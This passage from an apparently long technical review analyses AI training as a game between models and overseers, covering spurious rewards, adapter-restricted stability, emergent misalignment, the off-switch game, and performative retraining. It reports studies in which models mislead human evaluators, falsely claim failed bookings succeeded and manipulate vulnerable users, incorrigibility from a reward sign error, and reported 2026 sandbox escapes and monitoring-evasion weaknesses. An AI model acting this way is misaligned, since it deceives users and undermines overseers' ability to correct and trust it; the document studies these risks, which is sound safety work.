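Most of the extreme results come from Qwen models, which raises the question of what these models learn from rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward rules and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse with random rewards and rewards for wrong answers.

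Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing solutions in the style of a computer program, even though it could not run code. Before training, it wrote 65% of its solutions this way. These were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training with uninformative rewards, the share of program-like solutions rose to about 90% or higher. If each style's accuracy had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points, and a rise to 100% about 11.5. So at least about 10 of the 21.4 points must come from somewhere else.

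In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues offer a mechanism. The training algorithm limits how much one update can change a word's probability, and they show that this limit biases training toward whatever the model already tends to do.

Others disagree. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists two rival explanations and considers the question open. The first is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The second is that the bias is too small to matter and that strong models of any family can gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were not in Qwen's training data, but this doesn't settle whether Qwen had memorised the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that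 some random-reward runs also reached high accuracy from mid-training checkpoints of OLMo, so the effect is not confined to Qwen.

Morris and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, so their results can't show how much accuracy would improve if 13 parameters were trained with random rewards. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a random-reward run as a standard control. The low dimension isn't specific to Qwen, however. A Llama model reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained parameters, though Llama generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen. Low intrinsic dimension was also found in RoBERTa, which is several years older than both.

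The objection also matters for oversight. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training changes only the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. A few parameters may be enough to strengthen a habit like this, while behaviour that the model doesn't already tend to produce could take many more. And if a model improves almost as much whatever the reward, the overseer's choices barely affect it. In the game of checks and caution, this corresponds to a *b* close to zero, where play is stable only because the AI hardly reacts to the overseer.

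### The game inside a subspace

Suppose that the first premise is true and a developer trains the AI only through v. Write the overseer's parameters in the same form, with the identity matrix as its P if nothing restricts it, and let P now stand for the block matrix that holds both players' matrices. If *g* is the list of slopes with respect to the original parameters, the chain rule gives Pᵀg for the slopes with respect to v. Differentiating again gives the game Jacobian of the restricted game:

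PᵀJP

One guarantee survives the restriction. For any v,

vᵀ(PᵀJP)v = (Pv)ᵀJ(Pv)

If J has a positive definite symmetric part, the right side is positive whenever Pv is not zero. So if the columns of P are linearly independent, PᵀJP also has a positive definite symmetric part, and all its eigenvalues have positive real parts. A monotone game therefore stays monotone when training is restricted to any adapter. If the columns of P are orthonormal, the guaranteed rate of convergence is at least as good as it is without the adapter.

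This guarantee carries over from the large game to the small one, but the argument needs the reverse. The guarantee also requires the large game to be monotone, which is impossible when a network's training loss is nonconvex.

Without positive definiteness, restricting the game can destroy stability. The matrix

[[−1, 2], [−2, 3]]

has two eigenvalues, both equal to 1, so the full game is stable. If the second coordinate is frozen, only the −1 remains, and the first player moves away from the critical point. The second player's reactions were holding it there.

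The same thing can happen when a developer freezes some of one player's weights. In the three-number game of Berard and colleagues, the resting point is stable while all three numbers can change. If training can change only one of the generator's two numbers, stability depends on which one. When only the first can change, the Jacobian is [[−1, −1], [5, 0]], whose eigenvalues have real part −0.5, so play spirals away. When only the second can change, the Jacobian is [[2, −2], [4, 0]], and play settles.

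A restriction can also hide instability. In the unstable game of checks and caution (a = 2, b = −2), freezing either player leaves only the other's restoring force of 1, so the remaining dynamics are stable. A developer who tests a model against an audit rule that never changes would see training settle every time, but wouldn't learn what happens once the auditors respond.

The direction of the adapter can matter more than its size. In the earlier example of an overseer with one number and an AI with many weights, play is stable only if the couplings add up to more than −1. With 100 weights that each contribute 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, the sum is −2, so the full game is unstable. If the developer trains only one of the weights, the sum is −0.02 and play settles. But if the developer trains a single number that moves all 100 weights together, the sum is again −2 and play diverges.

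The adapter that trains one weight is stable because it gives the overseer almost no influence over the model. Developers want an adapter whose few parameters let rewards change behaviour a great deal. TinyLoRA performs well because it has this property, which can also make the coupling between the players strong.

Play can also come to rest in the restricted game at a point where it would keep moving in the full game. A critical point of the restricted game requires only Pᵀg = 0, so the original slopes need not be zero. Suppose an AI's loss is lowest when both of its weights equal 1, but the adapter can move only the first. Training then stops with the second weight still at its old value. If the developer later unfreezes that weight and resumes training, the policy starts to change again.

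The formula PᵀJP is also exact only if the weights depend linearly on v, as they do in TinyLoRA. Ordinary LoRA multiplies two trained matrices, which adds a term proportional to the original slopes. That term disappears at a critical point of the full game, but generally not at a point that is critical only for the adapter's parameters. The 207-parameter figure for RoBERTa-Large has the same complication, because that version of the method multiplies v by a trained scale for each layer. The strictly linear version needed 322 parameters.

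The second premise is therefore true by construction if developers confine training to an adapter. PᵀJP then describes the game they are running, and the other directions don't matter until somebody unfreezes them. If developers train all the weights, stability depends on J, and an analysis of a few directions can wrongly indicate either stability or instability.

### Few parameters, many behaviours

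A small adapter can change a model's behaviour outside the task the overseer is watching. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

Fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment with very little capacity. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it with rank-1 adapters on nine layers of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Six of the adapters contributed to bad behaviour in general, and two only to bad behaviour in the subject of the training data.

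Soligo and colleagues extracted one direction from the internal activity of a single misaligned model. Removing that direction from other models suppressed their bad behaviour too, even when those models had larger adapters and different training data. This partly supports the argument, since it suggests that general misbehaviour may have few dimensions inside the network. But the overseer sees the model's behaviour across every conversation it has, and the overseer's cost depends on that behaviour.

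*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce misalignment, but found the effect fragile. The researchers trained a model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, and checked its answers to eight harmless questions throughout. The model gave misaligned answers after the first stage. About 40 examples of sound advice eliminated these answers, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

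This apparent stability depended on a difference in answer length, which has nothing to do with safety. The sound answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, even though the adapter was the same.

A standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests did not clearly detect the problem, because emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to harmless requests. An overseer who relied on that test would have estimated almost no coupling between the adapter and the overseer's costs. The overseer could not have detected this mistake from the number of parameters, because one parameter can affect behaviours that nobody has thought to measure.

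### What the restriction leaves large

Researchers measure intrinsic dimension one task at a time, with a fixed objective. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that harder tasks need more parameters. The same random subspace can serve many tasks one after another, but an overseer usually wants a model to do all of them at once, with a single setting of v.

The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers hold only 208 bits, which limits what it can learn. If an overseer makes 300 yes-or-no corrections, none of them predictable from the others or from the original model, there are more possible sets of corrections than settings of the adapter. The adapter therefore can't learn every such set, however well training works. An overseer who keeps finding new problems would eventually need a larger adapter and a new stability analysis. Zhu and colleagues, whose guarantees depend on compressing the update, explicitly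 exclude environments that change between training and deployment.

Costs also remain nonlinear in v. TinyLoRA makes the weights a linear function of v, but the model's behaviour is not a linear function of the weights. Even a one-dimensional slice through a nonconvex cost can have several minima. Even if the argument's conclusion were true, the small-game results that apply would include Letcher's game with no equilibrium and the four-parameter limit cycle of Mazumdar and colleagues.

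Two of the most convenient results would still not apply to an AI with 13 parameters. The diagonal-and-determinant test and the theorem about ratios of learning rates both require each player to have only one parameter.

Finally, the adapter reduces the dimension of the AI's side of the game, but not of the human reviewers' policies. If a second model does the checking, a developer can restrict it to an adapter too, but the reduced game still leaves out the people who set its rewards.

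### A Jacobian small enough to measure

The best reply to these objections is to drop the claim that small-game theorems apply and argue instead that an adapter with few parameters makes the game Jacobian small enough to measure, so developers can check stability directly. For an AI with 13 trainable parameters and an overseer who controls one number, such as the audit rate, the Jacobian has only 14 × 14 = 196 entries.

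Developers could nudge each of the 14 numbers up and down, and estimate both players' slopes at each of the 28 settings. Estimating the overseer's slopes would require paired deployments of the kind described earlier, with one pair for each of the AI's parameters. This would be slow but possible for 13 parameters, and infeasible for the 65,000 parameters of a rank-8 LoRA on a single large matrix.

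Measurement error also matters less when the matrix is small. Suppose each entry has an independent random error of about 0.1, on a scale where the restoring forces are 1. The smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is then typically off by at most about 0.1 × √(2n), where *n* is the number of parameters. For 14 parameters this is about 0.5, so a measured value of 0.8 would be good evidence of local stability. For a million parameters it is about 140, and the measurement would be useless.

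Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for a language model and its overseers. The closest work, *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025), examines an adapter's activity rather than its Jacobian. A rank-1 LoRA on every layer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, recovered 73–90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave on three reasoning tests.

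Each of the adapter's 448 components produces one number per token, so Ward and colleagues could record all of its activity and look for patterns. They classed 22% of the components as responding to one clear feature, such as the word "Wait" or a mathematical symbol. They also tried to change the model's behaviour by amplifying these signals, with inconclusive results. Although the adapter has only 448 outputs, it has millions of trainable parameters, so its Jacobian would still be far too large to measure in this way.

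A developer who uses the reply has to accept the limits of a tiny adapter, including weaker performance on some tasks and little room for corrections given as worked examples. The measurement is local, so it doesn't cover large disturbances, and it becomes invalid if the developer unfreezes other weights. It can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because the overseer's entries in the matrix change whenever reviewers change how they respond.

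## Treating the human overseer as known and unchanging

Most small models avoid the problem of reviewers who change how they respond by treating the overseer as known and fixed, which combines three assumptions:

- The overseer's goals are known, so someone can write down the human's cost, as in the game of checks and caution.
- The overseer's way of responding is known. People with known goals still make mistakes, and the model has to specify how often they do and in which situations.
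- Neither the goals nor the way of responding changes during the interaction, whatever the AI system does.

A model can drop one of these assumptions and still depend on the others. The off-switch game, a standard model of whether an AI system would let a person shut it down, leaves the AI uncertain about the human's goals. But its results require the AI to know how the human responds, and the game ends after one round, so the human has no time to change.

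### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an AI that could take an action worth U to the human. U may be negative, and the AI has only a probability distribution over its value. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Both players receive the same payoff:

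| AI's choice | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The AI's incentive to wait is the expected payoff from waiting minus the better of the two alternatives:

Δ = E[p(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here p(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A rational human allows exactly the actions that help, so Δ is never negative. It is positive if the AI assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, because the human's decision then provides useful information.

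For example, suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for a rational human is worth 8, because the human blocks the bad cases. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the AI should defer only if *e* is below one third. An AI that is 95% sure the action is good should defer only if *e* is below about 9.5%. An AI that is certain of the action's value should defer only to a human who makes no mistakes.

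Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a smoother model of error, in which people rarely get important decisions wrong, and find the same trade-off between the AI's uncertainty and the human's unreliability. Designers could make the AI defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would also make it less useful.

The human's response also has to depend on U. If the AI models the human as stopping any action with the same probability, waiting is never better than the best alternative.

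The assumption that the overseer doesn't change can fail if the game repeats. Suppose the overseer notices that four out of five proposals are good and starts to approve everything. Waiting is then worth 4, the same as acting at once, so the AI no longer has a reason to wait, even though its goals and beliefs haven't changed.

### When the AI's model of the human is wrong

If the human in this example errs 20% of the time but the AI assumes 40%, the AI acts at once and earns 4 on average, whereas waiting would have earned 5.6. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies such errors in a repeated game where a human gives orders and a robot infers from them what the human wants. The best possible robot follows every order only if the human is rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that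 are right. One direction of the proof assumes that how the human gives orders does not change over time.

The effect of a wrong model depends on which part is wrong. A robot that adopts the preferences that best explain the human's orders behaves the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this robustness. If the robot's model omits something the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. Adding irrelevant features makes it obey more. Reducing the number of dimensions in a model of the overseer therefore makes the AI more likely to override the person. As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders and switch to its own judgment only if its model could account for them.

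*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an AI's uncertainty about goals does not protect against a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In one example, an action is worth 2 to the human if an unknown number θ is 0, and −50 if θ is 1. With a probability of 10%, a sign error makes the AI value the second case at +54. The faulty AI is still uncertain about θ, but it rates the action above shutting down for either value, so no instruction can stop it. The probability that the error occurs and θ is 1 is 5%, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. This loss is larger than the most the human could gain in the other cases.

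The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the AI draws correct conclusions from the human's actions. Programming the AI to obey shutdown commands unconditionally makes the expected result positive again, but only if the AI can't avoid situations in which the human can press the shutdown button. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues argue that an AI's conditional obedience is desirable, while Carey argues that it is a flaw.

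Later work makes the requirements more explicit. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee an AI of this kind respects shutdown requests, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what the human has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet a standard list of five requirements for accepting correction in every problem of a certain class. It proposes separate objectives in a strict order, so that no benefit from the task can outweigh the safety objectives. When a machine may refuse an order is still an open question. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the machine may also be wrong, so human operators should sometimes reject its refusal.

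### What disappears when the overseer is fixed

If the overseer never changes, the AI's loss depends only on the AI's own parameters, and the game becomes an ordinary optimization problem. An overseer who reacts to the AI also counts as fixed if the reactions follow an unchanging rule, because training can treat them as part of the environment. The game Jacobian then reduces to the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the training dynamics cannot rotate. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the loss falls at every step until training reaches a critical point.

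A proof of this kind shows that the AI's training settles, but it does not cover the case where the AI and the overseer adjust to each other. It leaves out the overseer's row of the Jacobian, which describes how the overseer changes in response to the AI.

In the unstable game of checks and caution (a = 2, b = −2), for example, training against a frozen overseer always converges. Suppose the overseer checks slightly more than usual, at h = 0.1, and keeps that rule until training converges. The AI settles at m = −0.2, which means less caution. The overseer then adopts its best reply, h = 0.4. The next run settles at m = −0.8, and the next rule is h = 1.6. A proof that each training run converges is correct, but the distance from the equilibrium quadruples each round.

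### Training that makes evaluators less accurate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually using an automatic substitute for their ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the outputs. They trained one model with seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Nobody told them whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

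| | Answers, general reward | Answers, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The questions had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing.

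The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 before. But the policy's wrong answers now came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote for them. An overseer's error rate therefore depends on both the overseer and the policy, so a rate measured before training can be wrong afterwards even if the overseer has not changed.

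In the off-switch example, the rise in the programming error rate from 31.3% to 45.7% crosses the threshold of one third. It lowers the value of waiting from about 4.2 to 2.5, while acting at once is worth 4. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally likely, which they were not in the experiment, but it shows how training on approval could remove an AI's reason to defer to the people who trained it.

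Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for true correctness misled people much less often, which is evidence that the imperfect reward was responsible. The programming result is weaker, with only ten evaluators and a P value of 0.049. The models were also small by current standards, and the study did not test whether more time or better tools would have protected the evaluators.

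### Goals that the AI can change

The evaluators in that experiment kept the same goal of identifying correct outputs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies people whose goals can change too. Its model adds the person's state of mind to the state of the world and lets the AI's actions alter both.

In one example, Bob initially rates each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible states of mind, whom the AI can switch irreversibly from one to the other. If the switch makes a higher long-run average rating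 possible, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause it.

Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait, for instance, can raise reward within a single step. Using the person's initial preferences throughout would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he started as one. Tomašev and colleagues' 2026 model of an assistant that pulls its user back toward past values describes a similar lock-in. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the AI often has to do nothing.

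In such cases, stability is not enough to make an outcome good. Bob and the system settle, and he has no complaint by his new preferences. An analyst who estimated his cost function at the end would find a stable point that suits both players. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same numbers, in a different scenario, can describe influence that people would welcome, so the mathematics alone can't determine which of Bob's preferences should count.

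Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for such behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by repeatedly retraining an eight-billion-parameter Llama language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. In one setting, the user acted on the model's advice before rating the rest of the conversation, so the model could improve its ratings by changing what the user did.

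When 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the AI model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Even if all those users switched from disapproval to approval, average approval would rise by only two percentage points. A low-dimensional game model with one average overseer would therefore miss nearly all of the effect.

Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. An overseer who relied on either remedy could become less able to notice the harmful behaviour.

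Williams and colleagues used language models as the users in these experiments and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The vulnerable users' descriptions also hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to recognise than real people would be. The results show that a model can learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are.

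### An overseer that changed its rules

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

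OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

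A game model with a fixed overseer could not describe these months, because OpenAI changed what its models could do and what its monitors could see, and twice stopped the models' learning. Before it resumed training, it also looked for the agents' best replies to its new restrictions, much as a Stackelberg leader would. But the case does not show that the loop is unstable. Two pauses in two months could mean that the process is settling down or getting worse, and outsiders can't measure how strongly the overseer and the models affect each other.

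### When one side is slow enough

The usual defence of treating the overseer as fixed is that institutions change slowly and training is fast, so the assumption causes little error over a short enough period.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, state the condition precisely. Both players' step sizes shrink over time, and the ratio

leader's step size / follower's step size

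has to approach zero. The leader then looks almost motionless to the follower, while the follower looks to the leader as if it had already settled on its best reply. An analyst can study the follower with the leader frozen, then study how the leader moves when the follower always gives that reply.

In the game of checks and caution, the AI's best reply is m = b·h. Substituting this into the overseer's slope, h + a·m, gives (1 + ab)·h. The slow stage is therefore stable exactly when ab > −1, the same condition as for the full game. Holding the overseer fixed is a valid way to analyse the fast stage, but the analyst then has to let the overseer change to analyse the slow stage.

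When a = 2, b = −2 and the overseer adjusts 100 times more slowly than the AI, the AI closes 99% of the gap to its best reply in about a fifth of the time that a disturbance in the level of checking takes to double. Researchers who stopped a study once the AI had settled would therefore report stability. An even slower overseer would delay the disturbance's growth but not prevent it.

Stability also depends on the size of each revision. If the AI trains to convergence between revisions and the overseer then takes one step of size γ down its own slope, each revision multiplies the deviation by 1 − 5γ when a = b = 2, so the process settles only if γ is below 0.4. If the overseer goes all the way to its best reply (γ = 1), the factor is −4, and the rules swing further each time in alternating directions, even though small revisions would have settled. With b = −2, the factor is 1 + 3γ, so the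 deviation grows whatever the revision size.

In Fiez and colleagues' algorithm, the leader also accounts for the follower's reply, which can make play less stable. In the two-number game, such an overseer's slope is (1 + 2ab)·h. If a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, an overseer who ignores the reply returns to the equilibrium, but one who anticipates it moves away because doing so lowers its own cost. The general theorem has a similar limit, since it guarantees that learning converges to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games but only to stable attractors in general-sum games.

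A single training run with a frozen reward model fits the condition well because the rules cannot change during the run. A series of runs fits it only if each one finishes before the next revision and the revisions are small. Frequent retraining on user ratings may not fit, because users can change their habits just as quickly. In the Washington experiments, the machine's speed alone moved people from one equilibrium to another. OpenAI's September pause gave the overseer time to act while the models stayed fixed, but blocking internet access was an abrupt change, so results for small revisions do not apply to it.

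Slow learning can even cause instability when players have more than one parameter. In the three-parameter game of Berard and colleagues, the resting point is stable only if the discriminator learns fast enough.

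## Retraining on people who respond to the model

A developer can hold the overseer fixed during one training run, but the data for the next run come from people who have since used the new model. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, studies this loop. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as two alternating steps, in which a developer optimizes a model and deploying it shifts the data. People's behaviour can change in every round, but the rule that links it to the deployed model stays the same.

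### The response and the theorem

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced the framework. If θ stands for a model's parameters, the distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that people produce once the developer deploys θ. The map's sensitivity ε limits how strongly people respond:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

The distance is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The developer does not need to know the map. In each round of retraining, the developer finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. A stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged.

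Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, from any start, if

ε < γ/β

Here γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning its minimum curvature in the parameters. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

The proof bounds how far apart two models can be after one round of retraining. If the models differ by *d*, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the two retrained models differ by at most (εβ/γ)·d. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together.

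The number of parameters does not appear in the condition, so size alone is not an obstacle. The developer also does not need perfect knowledge of the data. A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, presents a version in which the developer sees one response per deployment and takes one gradient step. This version converges below the same threshold if the steps shrink suitably and the noise is bounded.

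### One number, retrained

Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to the mean of people's responses, and that mean is 1 + ε·θ. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1.

If ε = 0.5, retraining from zero gives 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. At 2, people's responses average 2, so retraining leaves the model unchanged. If ε = 1.2, retraining from zero gives 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keeps growing. A stable point still exists at −5, but retraining moves the model away from it.

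People can also respond in the opposite direction. If responses average 1 − 1.2θ, retraining gives the sequence 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, and the swings keep growing. The theorem does not distinguish this case from the previous one because it uses only the size of the response. However, a developer who moves halfway to the new mean each time gets 0, 0.5, 0.45, 0.455 and settles. When responses average 1 + 1.2θ, retraining does not settle even with half steps. The game of checks and caution showed the same difference between b = 2 and b = −2.

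A stable model may not be the best one to deploy. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a biased coin, and stronger predictions make the coin more biased. With a basic bias of 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining settles at θ = 0.25, but the loss after deployment is lowest at θ = 0.33, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing loss this way steering, as opposed to learning. They compare stable points to echo chambers, since no one can tell from the data a stable model produces that a better model exists.

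### Why plain convexity is not enough

Suppose the loss is y·θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and people respond with y = ε·θ, where ε > 0. The loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but not strongly convex. If the current model is θ = 1, people respond with y = ε, and the best next model is θ = −1. People then respond with y = −ε, and the best model is θ = 1 again. Retraining alternates between these two models forever, however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is a stable point. Because the loss has no curvature, a slight shift in the data can move the best model from one end of its range to the other.

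Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail if the loss is not smooth or if ε reaches γ/β. No higher threshold would therefore work for every problem, but a particular problem may tolerate a much larger ε. In their simulation with credit records of 18,357 people, loan applicants changed three of ten features to look safer, and a bank retrained a logistic regression. A penalty on large weights made the loss strongly convex. With the reported constants, γ/β was at most about 0.027. When the bank took only one gradient step per round, every tested ε was too large to satisfy the theoretical limit, yet the model converged for small values and diverged for large ones.

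### From parameters to predictions

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) extends the theorem to neural networks by assuming that the loss is strongly convex in the predictions rather than the weights, as in games with hidden convexity. Half the squared error is strongly convex in the predictions with constant γ = 1, whatever network produces them.

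They also measure sensitivity between predictions. People respond to what a model outputs, so two sets of weights with the same outputs should produce the same data. Retraining converges if

√(Cε) · M/γ < 1

where M is the largest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction and C limits how much rarer any kind of input can become after a deployment.

The new condition requires a stricter measure of how far the data move than the earth mover's distance. Mofakhami and colleagues show this with an example in which deploying a model with slope *s* moves all the data to a single point that depends on *s*. Retraining replaces *s* with 3.75/*s*, so a slope that starts at 1.5 alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. They therefore use the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. This divergence is infinite if people start doing something that had no probability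 before, so the theorem can cover reviewers who change how often they approve an answer, but not users who invent a new kind of request.

Suppose reviewers see a model's predicted chance of approval before they judge an answer, and their approval rate rises by *k* percentage points for each percentage point the prediction rises. Under the simple one-number calculation, retraining settles if *k* is below 1. The condition of Mofakhami and colleagues is stricter. If the mix of answers stays the same and approval rates range from 10% to 90%, it requires *k* to be below about 0.3.

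For an actual network, the limit is half that, about 0.15. The full theorem requires that the average of any two allowed prediction functions is also allowed, which is generally not true for a network of fixed size. A second version drops this requirement for squared error but guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. This neighbourhood shrinks as the network approximates the ideal predictor better. Both versions also assume that each round of training reaches the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent on a network may not do.

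Mofakhami and colleagues tested a two-layer network with six hidden units, about 80 parameters, on the same kind of credit data. Each applicant's chance of rejection was the network's score plus a constant δ, and rejected applicants received some features from another applicant at random. Retraining settled both when δ was 0.7 and when it was 0.9, as the theorem predicts. But the guarantee holds only when δ is above two thirds, so every applicant's chance of rejection is also above two thirds, whatever the network's score. The experiment confirms the theorem for small networks with limited influence on the data.

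### Taming a strong response

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when people respond strongly, if part of their response does not depend on the model. The remedy is a penalty λ·θ² added to the squared error. In the one-number example, each round then gives

new θ = (1 + ε·θ) / (1 + λ)

With ε = 1.2, the model approaches 3.33 when λ = 0.5 and 1.25 when λ = 1, instead of diverging. The penalty makes the loop stable, but the value the model approaches depends on the penalty. Hardt therefore argues that the penalty preserves only the direction of the stable signal, so a platform could trust the ranking of its items but not their scores.

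The ranking can also fail if people respond more strongly to some items than to others. Suppose answer A has a quality of 1 and a rating that does not depend on the model (ε = 0), while answer B has a quality of 0.8 and an ε of 0.5. Their scores settle at quality/(1 + λ − ε), by Hardt's formula. With no penalty (λ = 0), A scores 1 and B scores 1.6, so the worse answer ranks higher. Only a penalty above 1.5 restores the correct order. Raters who are easier to influence on some topics, or by some styles of argument, could produce this error.

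Hardt also applies the idea to language models trained on a mixture of real text and their own output. With ideal training, the gap between the model and the real text shrinks each round by a factor equal to the share of generated text. If that share is 90%, about 12% of the gap remains after 20 rounds. If the developer keeps all earlier data and adds the same mixture each round, the gap shrinks far more slowly, and halving it eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand. These results assume that nobody selects among the model's outputs.

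### A language model that learns from its users

The selection of training data matters a great deal in practice. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small Qwen3 models every night on those of their own attempts at a task that a judge had selected. The main task was shopping in a simulated online store, with test scores from 0 to 100. The users were also simulated, and the training used a LoRA adapter.

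The score rose from 13 to 62 within a week when the judge knew the true result of each purchase, and it stayed near that level in one year-long run. When the model instead judged its own attempts after hearing the user's reaction, the score peaked at about 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14 and averaged 5 after a year.

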